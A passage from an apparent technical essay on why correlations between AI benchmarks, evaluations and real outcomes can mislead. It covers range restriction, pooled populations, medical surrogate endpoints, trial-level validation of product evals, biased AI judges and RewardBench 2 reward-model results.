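r(all) = u × r / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

Here r is the correlation in the restricted group, and u is the standard deviation of scores across all models divided by that in the restricted group. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points across all models and 5 points among the best ones, so u is 4. Then a correlation of 0.8 across all models corresponds to only 0.32 among the best. The 0.8 is useful for comparing a frontier model with one from years ago, and the 0.32 for choosing between two frontier models. If one link in a chain is 0.32 among the best models, the other must be at least about 0.95 to guarantee the sign of the chained correlation.

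Perlitz and colleagues found this pattern in real benchmarks. Two benchmarks could agree well over a wide range of models but poorly over the top few. Agreement was lower among models next to each other in the ranking than among the same number of models drawn at random, and the gap widened as the groups got smaller.

The formula can turn a low correlation among top models into a higher one, but the result may be unreliable. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, explain that the formula is usually used to judge an entrance test when only the admitted applicants have later results. They note that it requires a straight-line relationship with equal scatter around the line. Benchmark scores may well violate both requirements near the maximum, where models bunch together whatever their ability. In personnel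 psychology, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that researchers had systematically overcorrected for restricted range, and that selection methods predict job performance considerably less well than the field had believed.

Selecting on a combination of scores can create a negative correlation between scores that are otherwise unrelated. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants with a test score and a school grade that were practically uncorrelated (0.01), and admitted the top 20% by the sum of the two. Among those admitted, the correlation was −0.71, because anyone with a low test score needed a high grade to get in. The test's correlation with later success also fell, from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those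 admitted. A researcher who studies only the top models on a leaderboard ranked by average score selects in the same way, and may find trade-offs between skills that don't exist among models in general.

### Old and new models together

Pooling different groups can create a correlation that exists in none of them. In this invented example, each pair is a model's question score and troubleshooting rating.

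| Year of release | Four models (score %, rating) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | (20, 2), (20, 4), (30, 2), (30, 4) |
| 2025 | (60, 7), (60, 9), (70, 7), (70, 9) |

Within each year the correlation is exactly 0, since models with higher scores have the same average rating as models with lower ones. Across all eight models it is 0.90. For two groups of equal size and equal spread, with no correlation inside either, the pooled correlation is:

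r = d₁d₂ / √[(d₁² + 4)(d₂² + 4)]

where d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the two groups' averages on each quantity, measured in standard deviations within a group. In the table the gaps are 8 and 5. Gaps of only 2 on each quantity would already give a correlation of 0.5. Pooling can also produce negative correlations, if the group that is higher on one quantity is lower on the other. In simulations for gene-activity data, *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data* combined groups with zero correlation inside each and got pooled values from −0.56 to 0.48 through differences in averages alone.

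Release date can easily raise the correlations between AI benchmarks, because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI names it as a major influence on its own figures. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so their rankings have more room to differ between tests. Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed scores from a large public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor behind them, which one might take for general ability, appears to mostly reflect model size.

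If two tests correlate at 0.73 with each other and each correlate at 0.8 with release date, their partial correlation after controlling for date is (0.73 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.25. A chain of such tests could pass every check on the strength of its links, and the guaranteed range would be correct for the pooled models, but it would mostly reflect the fact that newer models score higher on everything.

A correlation can also change sign between a population and its subgroups, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that such reversals are more common than people think. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found one on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The rank correlation between a mathematics test (MATH) and a reasoning test (MuSR) was about 0.50 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in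 a subset of 188 models with more detailed results.

In their introduction, Sha and Zhao give model size as the explanation, but their own check doesn't support this. Controlling for size reduces the positive correlation in the wider population to 0.32, so size accounts for part of it, but changes the negative correlation in the subset only from −0.635 to −0.625. They suggest that the way the subset was chosen, or differences in training, may be responsible. The subset overrepresents well-known models, so selection on overall success, as in the admissions example, is a plausible explanation, though nobody has shown that it is correct.

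### Links from different populations

In the virology chain, one researcher might compare models and find that those with higher question scores tend to give better troubleshooting advice. Another might compare novices who all use one model and find that those who get better advice succeed more often. The first data set has a row for each model and the second has a row for each person, so no correlation matrix contains both links and the guaranteed range doesn't apply. A link measured across firms, such as between AI use and output per worker, has the same problem.

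The formula still produces an answer when one correlation is measured across models and the other within a single model, but that answer can be wrong. In the earlier invented answers from models U, V and W, technical detail and help to novices correlated at 1 across the models' averages but at −1 among the answers of any one model. If question scores also correlated with detail at 1 across the three models, an evaluator who took the correlation between detail and help from model V's answers would enter 1 and −1. The formula would then give a correlation of exactly −1 between scores and help, when the true correlation across models is 1.

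Even when every row is a model, the correlations in the chain may come from different sets of models, because few models take every test. *Missing values and pairwise correlations* (2012), from the statistical software company SAS, gives a small example of what can go wrong. Its six rows can be read as models and its three columns as tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing | 3 | 2 |
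| 2 | 8 | missing | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

If we compute each correlation from all the models that took both tests, tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.49, tests 2 and 3 at 0.42, and tests 1 and 3 at −0.72. No complete set of scores could have these three correlations, because if the first two are 0.49 and 0.42, the third cannot be below −0.58. Model 2, which scored high on test 1 and low on test 3, did not take test 2, so it affects only the correlation between tests 1 and 3.

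Conflicting correlations can be hard to spot. SAS's *When is a correlation matrix not a correlation matrix?* gives the trio 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which is just outside the limits because two correlations of 0.9 require the third to be at least 0.62. Software can make the arithmetic consistent by replacing an impossible matrix with the nearest possible one, but the correlations still come from different models.

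An evaluator with a chain usually doesn't get even this warning, because an impossible matrix shows up only when someone has measured the third correlation. Any two links are compatible with some value of the third. The best available check is probably the one in TIBCO's *How to Identify Biases Caused by the Bias due to Pairwise Deletion*, which compares the mean and standard deviation of the shared quantity across samples. If troubleshooting ability averages 4 in one study and 8 in the other, the links describe different populations. Similar averages are reassuring but don't prove that the populations match.

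### What ranks repair

Rank correlation solves the problem of measuring relationships that are curved. If five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one test and 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on another, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.76 because the relationship is a steep curve. Epoch AI uses ranks because progress on benchmarks rarely follows a straight line. Ranks also limit the influence of a single extreme score.

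For three quantities, the guaranteed range is the same for Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's coefficient computed on the ranks. *The exact dimensional threshold for Spearman rank-correlation compatibility* (2026) proves that the two coefficients allow exactly the same correlation matrices for up to nine quantities, but that for ten or more, some Pearson matrices are impossible for Spearman.

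Kendall's tau has tighter limits. If there are no ties, and question scores and troubleshooting ability put 90% of pairs of models in the same order, their tau is 0.8. If troubleshooting ability and novice success also agree on 90% of pairs, then question scores and novice success can disagree on at most 10% + 10% = 20% of pairs, so their tau is at least 0.6. In general, if the two known taus are a and b, the third is at least a + b − 1.

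This is less of an improvement than it seems on the 0.28 guaranteed by two Pearson correlations of 0.8, because a tau of 0.8 is harder to reach. In normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of 0.59. Two taus of 0.59 guarantee a third tau of only 0.18, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.28 again. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson correlations between real benchmarks were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's, so a study that calls anything above 0.8 "strong" sets a stricter standard if it uses tau.

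Converting scores to ranks doesn't fix small samples, noise or mismatched populations. It can make noise matter more among models with nearly equal scores, because a lead of a tenth of a point can count as much as a lead of ten points. It also doesn't remove correlation created by pooling different groups. In the table of models from 2022 and 2025, Spearman's correlation is 0.8 across all eight models but 0 within each year.

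## When a good correlate is a bad guide to interventions

Suppose that, across a large and well-chosen set of models, those with higher question scores help novices more. A developer who then raises a model's score still doesn't know whether novices will benefit. Existing models differ in many ways at once, including size, training data and age, but new instructions can raise a model's score without changing any of these.

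Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. They often can't wait years to see whether a treatment keeps people alive, so they use something they can measure sooner, such as a blood test or the size of a tumour. A surrogate is a proxy used to judge an intervention's effect on a target that is slower or more expensive to measure.

### The heart-rhythm trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die of heart problems, and several drugs suppress the extra beats. In the 1980s, researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing them prevents sudden death. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review article, they enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers confirmed that a drug could suppress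 a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to a drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients for whom treatment worked, as measured by the surrogate, extra beats.

The researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, ahead of schedule. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. Arrhythmia deaths, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent, were also more common on the drugs, with 43 compared with 16 on placebo.

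None of this contradicts the original correlation. Extra beats may well be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case removing them wouldn't repair the damage. The drugs also caused harm themselves, through a mechanism the researchers couldn't identify.

### A perfect correlate that fails

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment has to affect both the surrogate and the target, and the surrogate has to predict the target. The hardest criterion to meet is that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the target. This is conditional independence again, with the treatment at one end of the chain and the target at the other. The CAST results seem inconsistent with this criterion. If fewer extra beats meant a lower risk whatever the treatment, the patients on the drugs should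 have died less often.

Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, showed that even a correlation of 1 within each group of a trial does not make a marker a valid surrogate, though many researchers had believed that a strong enough correlation would. Here is their argument with invented numbers. In the control group, each patient's risk in per cent is exactly 2 times their marker level, and the average level is 5, so the average risk is 10%. In the treated group, each patient's risk is exactly 4 times their marker level, and the average level is 4, so the average risk is 16%. The treatment has lowered the marker but raised the risk. If Prentice's main criterion held, both groups would lie on the same line, and a lower marker would always mean a lower risk.

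The slope can change because a surrogate often combines things that differ in importance. Baker and Kramer discuss adenomas, growths in the colon that sometimes turn into cancer. Suppose 40% of untreated people have an adenoma and one in ten of these becomes cancerous, for a cancer rate of 4%. A drug that mostly prevents the harmless kind might halve the number of people with adenomas to 20%, but if one in four of the remaining cases becomes cancerous, the cancer rate rises to 5%. Baker and Kramer point to a similar pattern in a trial of the drug finasteride, where fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer but a larger share of the cancers were high-grade. Similarly, an AI developer could raise a model's pass rate by removing many trivial errors, even while adding a few serious ones.

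A surrogate that works for one kind of treatment can fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and strokes. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events.

### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the target, yet the treatment makes the target worse. This can happen without a hidden side effect, as an invented example shows. A developer replaces an assistant with a new version, and 100 people use each version for the same task.

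| Users | Number | Get a correct answer, old version | Get a correct answer, new version | Succeed without a correct answer | Succeed with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 60 | 30 | 60 | 80% | 90% |
| Novices | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 70 | | |

With the new version, the number of people who succeed falls from 71 to 66, even though more people get a correct answer and a correct answer raises everyone's chance of success. Another 30 experienced users get a correct answer, but this adds only 3 successes because most of them would have succeeded without one. Ten fewer novices get a correct answer, and as a result 8 fewer of them succeed.

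A researcher who studied either version alone would approve of the surrogate. With the old version, 90% of users who get a correct answer succeed, compared with 52% of those who don't. With the new version, the figures are 90% and 10%. Users without a correct answer do much worse with the new version, so comparing the two versions shows that the surrogate fails Prentice's main criterion.

Meeting the criterion wouldn't guarantee the right sign either. In the earlier example of steady and erratic models, a model's type affected success only through its ability, and the sign still reversed. Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur with surrogates that satisfy the definitions statisticians had proposed by then. So the signs of the two links alone don't determine the sign of a treatment's effect on the target. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*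 (2016) gives conditions that rule out the paradox and that researchers can check against observed data.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Around 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians developed a more direct test. They collect many randomised trials and estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the target in each one. If the effect on the surrogate reliably predicts the effect on the target across trials, the surrogate has *trial-level surrogacy*. This is separate from *individual-level surrogacy*, which means that the surrogate is associated with the target among patients.

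*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates in breast cancer that appear to predict patients' outcomes equally well. The first is a complete response, in which drug treatment before surgery leaves no detectable tumour. Patients with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on complete response accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

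The second surrogate, for patients with HER2-positive early breast cancer, is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 among patients. Across 8 trials with 21,480 patients, leaving out one outlying trial, R² was 0.85, with an interval from 0.67 to 1. This surrogate saves a lot of time because a fifth of patients relapse or die within about 6 years, whereas it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

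Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a measure can have one kind of surrogacy without the other. A treatment may affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as a toxic drug does. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment, which creates a correlation among patients that no treatment caused. Doctors may also react to the surrogate by giving stronger therapy to patients who don't have a complete response, which narrows the difference in survival between treatments. AI developers react in the same way when they add safeguards to a model because it scored high on a test of dangerous knowledge.

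A surrogate that predicts treatment effects well in one set of trials can also predict them less well in later ones. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease progressed predicted effects on survival almost perfectly across 10 early trials (R² of 0.98). In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, when patients had more treatments available after progression, R² was only 0.46.

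### Four claims about an evaluation

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to AI products. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks which changes a company can release, or "ship", because they improved an automated evaluation, and which it should first put through an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. The running example is a customer-support agent. The evaluation checks whether the agent's replies to sampled requests are correct, and the outcome is whether customers' problems stay resolved for seven days without help from a person.

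A developer who calls such an evaluation valid might mean any of four things:

| Claim | What each row represents | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | An answer | An AI judge labels answers as people do |
| Cross-system | A model | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit-level | A user in one experiment | The surrogate and the outcome for the same users |
| Trial-level | A change to the product | The effects of past changes on both measures |

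Developers usually check the first two, but a decision to ship depends on the fourth. They can rarely check the third, because the evaluation is run on test requests while the outcome is measured on real users, so no data point includes both measures.

Unit-level surrogacy, in Prentice's sense, and trial-level surrogacy don't imply each other. Schultzberg proves this with two constructed cases. In the first, every change raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the surrogate, so Prentice's criteria hold within each experiment. But the value of a point varies between experiments. When a change adds 1 point, each point is worth either 1 or −1 to users, with equal odds. When it adds 2, each is worth 0.5 or −0.5, again with equal odds. Every change therefore helps or harms users by exactly 1, and the two outcomes are equally likely whether the surrogate rises by 1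 point or 2.

In the second case, each change shifts the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount, but the two are uncorrelated among users of any one version. Prentice's main criterion fails, because knowing which version a user had helps predict the outcome even when the surrogate is known. Yet each change's effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome.

The first case is extreme, since the surrogate has to predict the wrong direction for half of all changes. Still, complete response in breast cancer comes fairly close, with a strong association among patients and almost none across trials.

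### Learning from past launches

To estimate trial-level surrogacy, a company needs records of past changes with both effects measured. Schultzberg's example assumes 200 such changes, which is realistic for a large company. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) cites a study of surrogates that used 200 A/B tests at Netflix.

Noise weakens this correlation like any other. In the example, the true effects on the evaluation have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome, the true effects and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed one will be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A company that mistook the observed R² for the true one might abandon a useful evaluation.

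Each experiment provides standard errors, so the company can subtract the variance due to noise from the variance it observes. Schultzberg simulated this correction with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and noise as large as the true differences. The estimated R² averaged 0.13 without the correction and 0.53 with it. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by 0.17.

The correction can also make an evaluation look far too good. If a company computes the evaluation and the outcome from the same user sessions, their errors are likely to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, an R² of 0.60 came out as 0.98. The correction can also inflate R² when the records include only changes that had already passed some informal check. Restricting the range normally weakens a correlation, but here it can shrink the observed spread so much that the correction subtracts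 more noise than there is variance. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 then came out as 1.

The records also have to describe the same kind of change as the one being predicted. Mixing prompt edits with model replacements can create a relationship that doesn't exist within either group, as in the earlier example of old and new models. Schultzberg considers validation across models the extreme case of this problem, because it pools systems with very different capabilities and then applies the result to small changes in one product.

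### Ship, test or kill

Given good estimates, the decision rule is simple. In the running example, past changes improved the outcome by 0.05 points on average and the evaluation by 0.5. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best prediction for a new change is:

predicted effect on the outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (gain on the evaluation − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. For a gain of 2.94 points, the prediction is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. That leaves a 10% chance that the change has no effect or does harm. A company willing to accept that risk can ship any change that gains at least 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, it can drop any change that loses at least 3.02 points, and it should A/B test everything in between.

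How many experiments this saves depends on the strength of the relationship:

| True R² across changes | Correlation | Gain needed to ship (points) | Shipped | Killed | Still need an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with a correlation of 0.95 across changes, the company would have to test more than half of them, because most changes have small effects and the evaluation is too noisy to show their direction with 90% confidence.

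These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship. When Schultzberg estimated it from simulated records of 100 changes and set the acceptable risk at 5%, the actual share of bad launches exceeded 5% for one set of records in five. With 400 changes, it exceeded 5% for 6% of the sets. A hidden subgroup caused a much larger error. When one change in five came from a group with a weaker link between evaluation and outcome, 26% of launches were bad under a rule meant to keep that share to at most 10%, although the estimate of the overall R² was nearly right.

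### A judge that turns a gain into a loss

Many evaluations use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the old and new versions of the model being graded, it shrinks the measured difference between them without changing its sign. But if the judge is less accurate on one version than on the other, the measured difference can have the wrong sign.

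In Schultzberg's example, the judge passes 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity). The old version gives good answers 63% of the time and the new version 65%, a real gain of 2 points. Suppose the new version has an unfamiliar style, so the judge passes only 87% of its good answers.

- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% passed
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% passed

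The judge reports a loss of 0.25 points. If its sensitivity had been the same for both versions, it would have reported a gain of 1.7 points. Running the evaluation on more requests would only make the wrong answer more precise. If all the company knew was that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differed by at most 3 points between the versions, it could conclude only that the true effect was between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

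This kind of bias is plausible because researchers have found that models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from both versions and estimate the judge's accuracy for each version. Much validation of AI judges amounts to a check on the old version alone, which wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Outcomes that nobody measures any more

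Once a company starts using the rule, it runs A/B tests only on the changes in the middle, so it no longer learns what happens to users after the launches it made on the evaluation alone. Schultzberg proves that the data from those tests are compatible with any share of these launches being bad, from none to all.

In one simulation, changes with large gains on the evaluation begin at some point to make the outcome worse, as might happen if developers learned to satisfy the judge without helping users. The company keeps shipping about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31% of those it ships are bad, rather than the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also A/B tests a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise ship untested, it detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of launches.

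### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on real experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, in which a media site showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

Across 183 experiments, the corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain such a low figure, since the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a headline without an A/B test, so it sent all 183 changes to a test. When the headlines were split into ten types, the highest R² for any type was 0.15, and with only 9 to 27 experiments in each, none of the relationships was distinguishable from zero.

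But the judge rated informativeness, while readers may be more likely to click on a headline that leaves something out. The instructions told the judge to look for headlines that did not withhold the point to force a click. Given that mismatch, one would expect a weak relationship. The test shows that the rule prevents action on an uninformative evaluation, but it is poor evidence about evaluations designed to match their outcome.

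### Checking each new version on a labelled sample

A company without a long record of experiments could instead use the method in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). A cheap AI judge scores every answer, and a more trusted, more expensive grader labels a small share of them. The company uses the labelled answers to learn what label to expect given the judge's score and, optionally, the answer's length. It then uses the judge's scores for a new version of the system to predict that version's average label.

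The prediction is right if the errors average out to zero on the new version. This condition is easier to meet than Prentice's, because the method can overrate half of a version's answers, underrate the other half, and still get the average right. It is also easy to check. The trusted grader labels a small sample of the new version's answers, and if the average error is clearly different from zero, the developer either refits the predictions or reports no figure. A version that passes could still have errors that cancel out between groups of users, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest finer checks where that matters.

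The test of the method used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and five versions of a system. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly. When the raw judge scores were treated as labels, the resulting 95% intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. One version was instructed to be unhelpful. Its answers were on average 0.31 worse than their judge scores indicated, and the check detected this gap.

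The trusted grader in these tests was GPT-5, not a person. The results show that a cheap model can stand in for one that costs 16 times as much, but they don't show how well either agrees with users. The method also needs a target that someone can label before launch. A grader can assess whether a reply looks correct, but not whether the customer will return within a week. For outcomes like that, a company still needs an A/B test or a record of how past changes turned out.

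### Evaluation gains that did predict outcomes

Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers, has published a record of this kind. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers waiting for a bank card. The team wrote AI judges for five specific requirements, such as checking the delivery data and handling replacement cards correctly. They then ran A/B tests comparing ten variants of the agent with the same baseline.

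Variants that failed the judges' checks less often also satisfied customers more. The two best variants reduced the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points, and customer satisfaction rose by 37 points. The satisfaction score comes from asking customers, right after the conversation, how likely they are to recommend the service. A variant that barely improved on the checks brought almost no gain in satisfaction. The share of problems resolved without human staff also rose, by 29 percentage points, which suggests that satisfaction didn't rise merely because more difficult customers were passed to staff.

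This is trial-level evidence, with a product change in each row, and the correlation is in the expected direction. Its strength is less clear, because Gupta and colleagues call it strong but give no coefficient. Even a correlation of 0.9 from ten independent changes would have a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98, and these changes weren't independent, because later variants built on earlier ones. The baseline was also easy to beat, since it could only look up articles and transfer customers to staff. The team used the judges' scores to drop unpromising variants, so the results can't show how often the judges rejected a variant that customers would have liked.

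The four judges with published results agreed with Nubank's analysts on only 73% to 89% of new examples. That was apparently enough to track large differences between variants, which fits Schultzberg's point that agreeing on individual answers is separate from predicting outcomes across changes. It probably also helped that the judges checked for concrete failures customers would notice, such as a botched card replacement, and that the team designed its changes to fix those failures.

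Nubank used the same approach for four other agents, and satisfaction rose for all of them, but the gains bore little relation to the improvements on the checks. For the agent that handles overdue debts, failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For the agent that explains credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Each agent had different judges, so points on one agent's checks aren't comparable with points on another's. A rule fitted to the card-delivery agent would have badly underestimated the gain for the debt agent and overestimated it for the credit-limit agent.

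## Reward models from benchmark accuracy to trained behaviour

Nubank needed real customers to find out whether its evaluation scores predicted anything. Researchers who study reward models can work faster by scoring several on a benchmark, training the same language model with each, and comparing the results. Reward model research is one of the few areas of AI evaluation where researchers have measured both links of a chain as well as the correlation between its ends.

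### From human preferences to a useful model

The full chain has six parts:

1. Human preferences.
2. Preference data, usually pairs of answers with one marked as better.
3. The reward model.
4. The reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of answers it has not seen.
5. The language model that developers train with the reward model.
6. The usefulness of that language model to people.

Researchers rarely measure either end of the chain. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many of their reward models on 270,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4o, rather than people, had compared. They judged the resulting language models by their average score on nine tests, not by asking users. Other researchers replace human judgement with a strong reward model that they treat as the truth. The results of both approaches therefore describe the middle of the chain, from benchmark accuracy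 to the measured quality of the trained model.

Most reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the winner of a comparison. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible across all the pairs:

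loss = ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.31 when the better answer leads by 1 point, 0.69 when the two tie, and 1.31 when the better answer trails by 1 point. Benchmark accuracy is cruder because it gives a reward model full credit for a pair whether the better answer leads by 3 points or by 0.003.

### Choosing answers or changing the model

Best-of-N sampling means picking the highest-scoring of N answers a language model has written to the same question. The language model doesn't change, and all that matters is which answer scores highest.

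Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does change the language model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with better scores than expected become more likely. It then repeats this many times, keeping each update small. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the algorithm maximises:

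average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalised. The penalty limits the change but doesn't prevent it.

### Seventeen reward models

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

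Malik and colleagues first tested whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average best-of-N result was 0.87. All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model. The researchers had also tried stronger models, but those models gave so many correct answers that the reward model's choice mattered less. The 0.87 may therefore not carry over to stronger models.

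Benchmark accuracy correlates with best-of-N results at 0.87. By the formula for two links, this guarantees a positive correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results only if best-of-N and PPO results correlate at more than 0.49. It would be natural to expect those two to correlate, since a reward model that picks good answers should also be good for training.

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with 17 different reward models, so we can check this. The table below gives their published scores. The PPO column shows each trained model's average score on nine tests. The starting model averaged 54.1 on the same tests.

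| Reward model | Type | Benchmark | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Matched | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Matched | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Matched | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Matched | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Matched | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Matched | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Matched | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Matched | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
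| 10 | Matched, deliberately poor | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Matched, deliberately poor | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Matched, deliberately poor | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Different lineage | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Different lineage | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Different lineage | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Different training prompts | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Different training prompts | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

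"Matched" means that the researchers built the reward model from a Tulu model, like the one they were training, and that its preference data included the kind of prompts they used for PPO. They made the three poor reward models by training them on flipped labels, which marked worse answers as better. They built reward models 13 to 15 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead. They built reward models 16 and 17 from a Tulu model but trained them only on Skywork, a different preference dataset.

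The correlations, calculated from the table, depend heavily on which reward models we include:

| Reward models included | Number | Benchmark and best-of-N | Best-of-N and PPO | Benchmark and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| All except the three poor ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.54 | −0.72 |
| Matched, without the poor ones | 9 | 0.71 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

With all 17, link correlations of 0.91 and 0.85 guarantee a positive end-to-end correlation, between 0.56 and 0.99. The actual correlation is 0.72, slightly below the product of the links (0.78).

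Without the three poor reward models, the benchmark still predicts best-of-N results fairly well, but reward models that score higher on it tend to produce worse trained models. The weak point is the second link, between best-of-N and PPO results. Someone who had seen only the 0.65 and assumed that this link was positive would have wrongly predicted that higher benchmark scores go with better trained models.

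The correlation of 0.72 between benchmark and PPO results depends mostly on one reward model. Reward model 12 scored 6.1 on the benchmark, and PPO training with it ruined the language model. Without it, the correlation across the other 16 falls to 0.21.

### Where the reversal comes from

The five mismatched reward models average 69.4 on the benchmark and 56.4 after PPO, while the nine good matched ones average 60.6 and 60.1. Pooling the two groups therefore produces a negative correlation, as in the earlier examples.

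The nine matched reward models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but their PPO results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7, which leaves hardly any variation to predict. PPO differences this small could easily come from chance in training. The correlation is −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.49, so the true relationship could be positive or negative.

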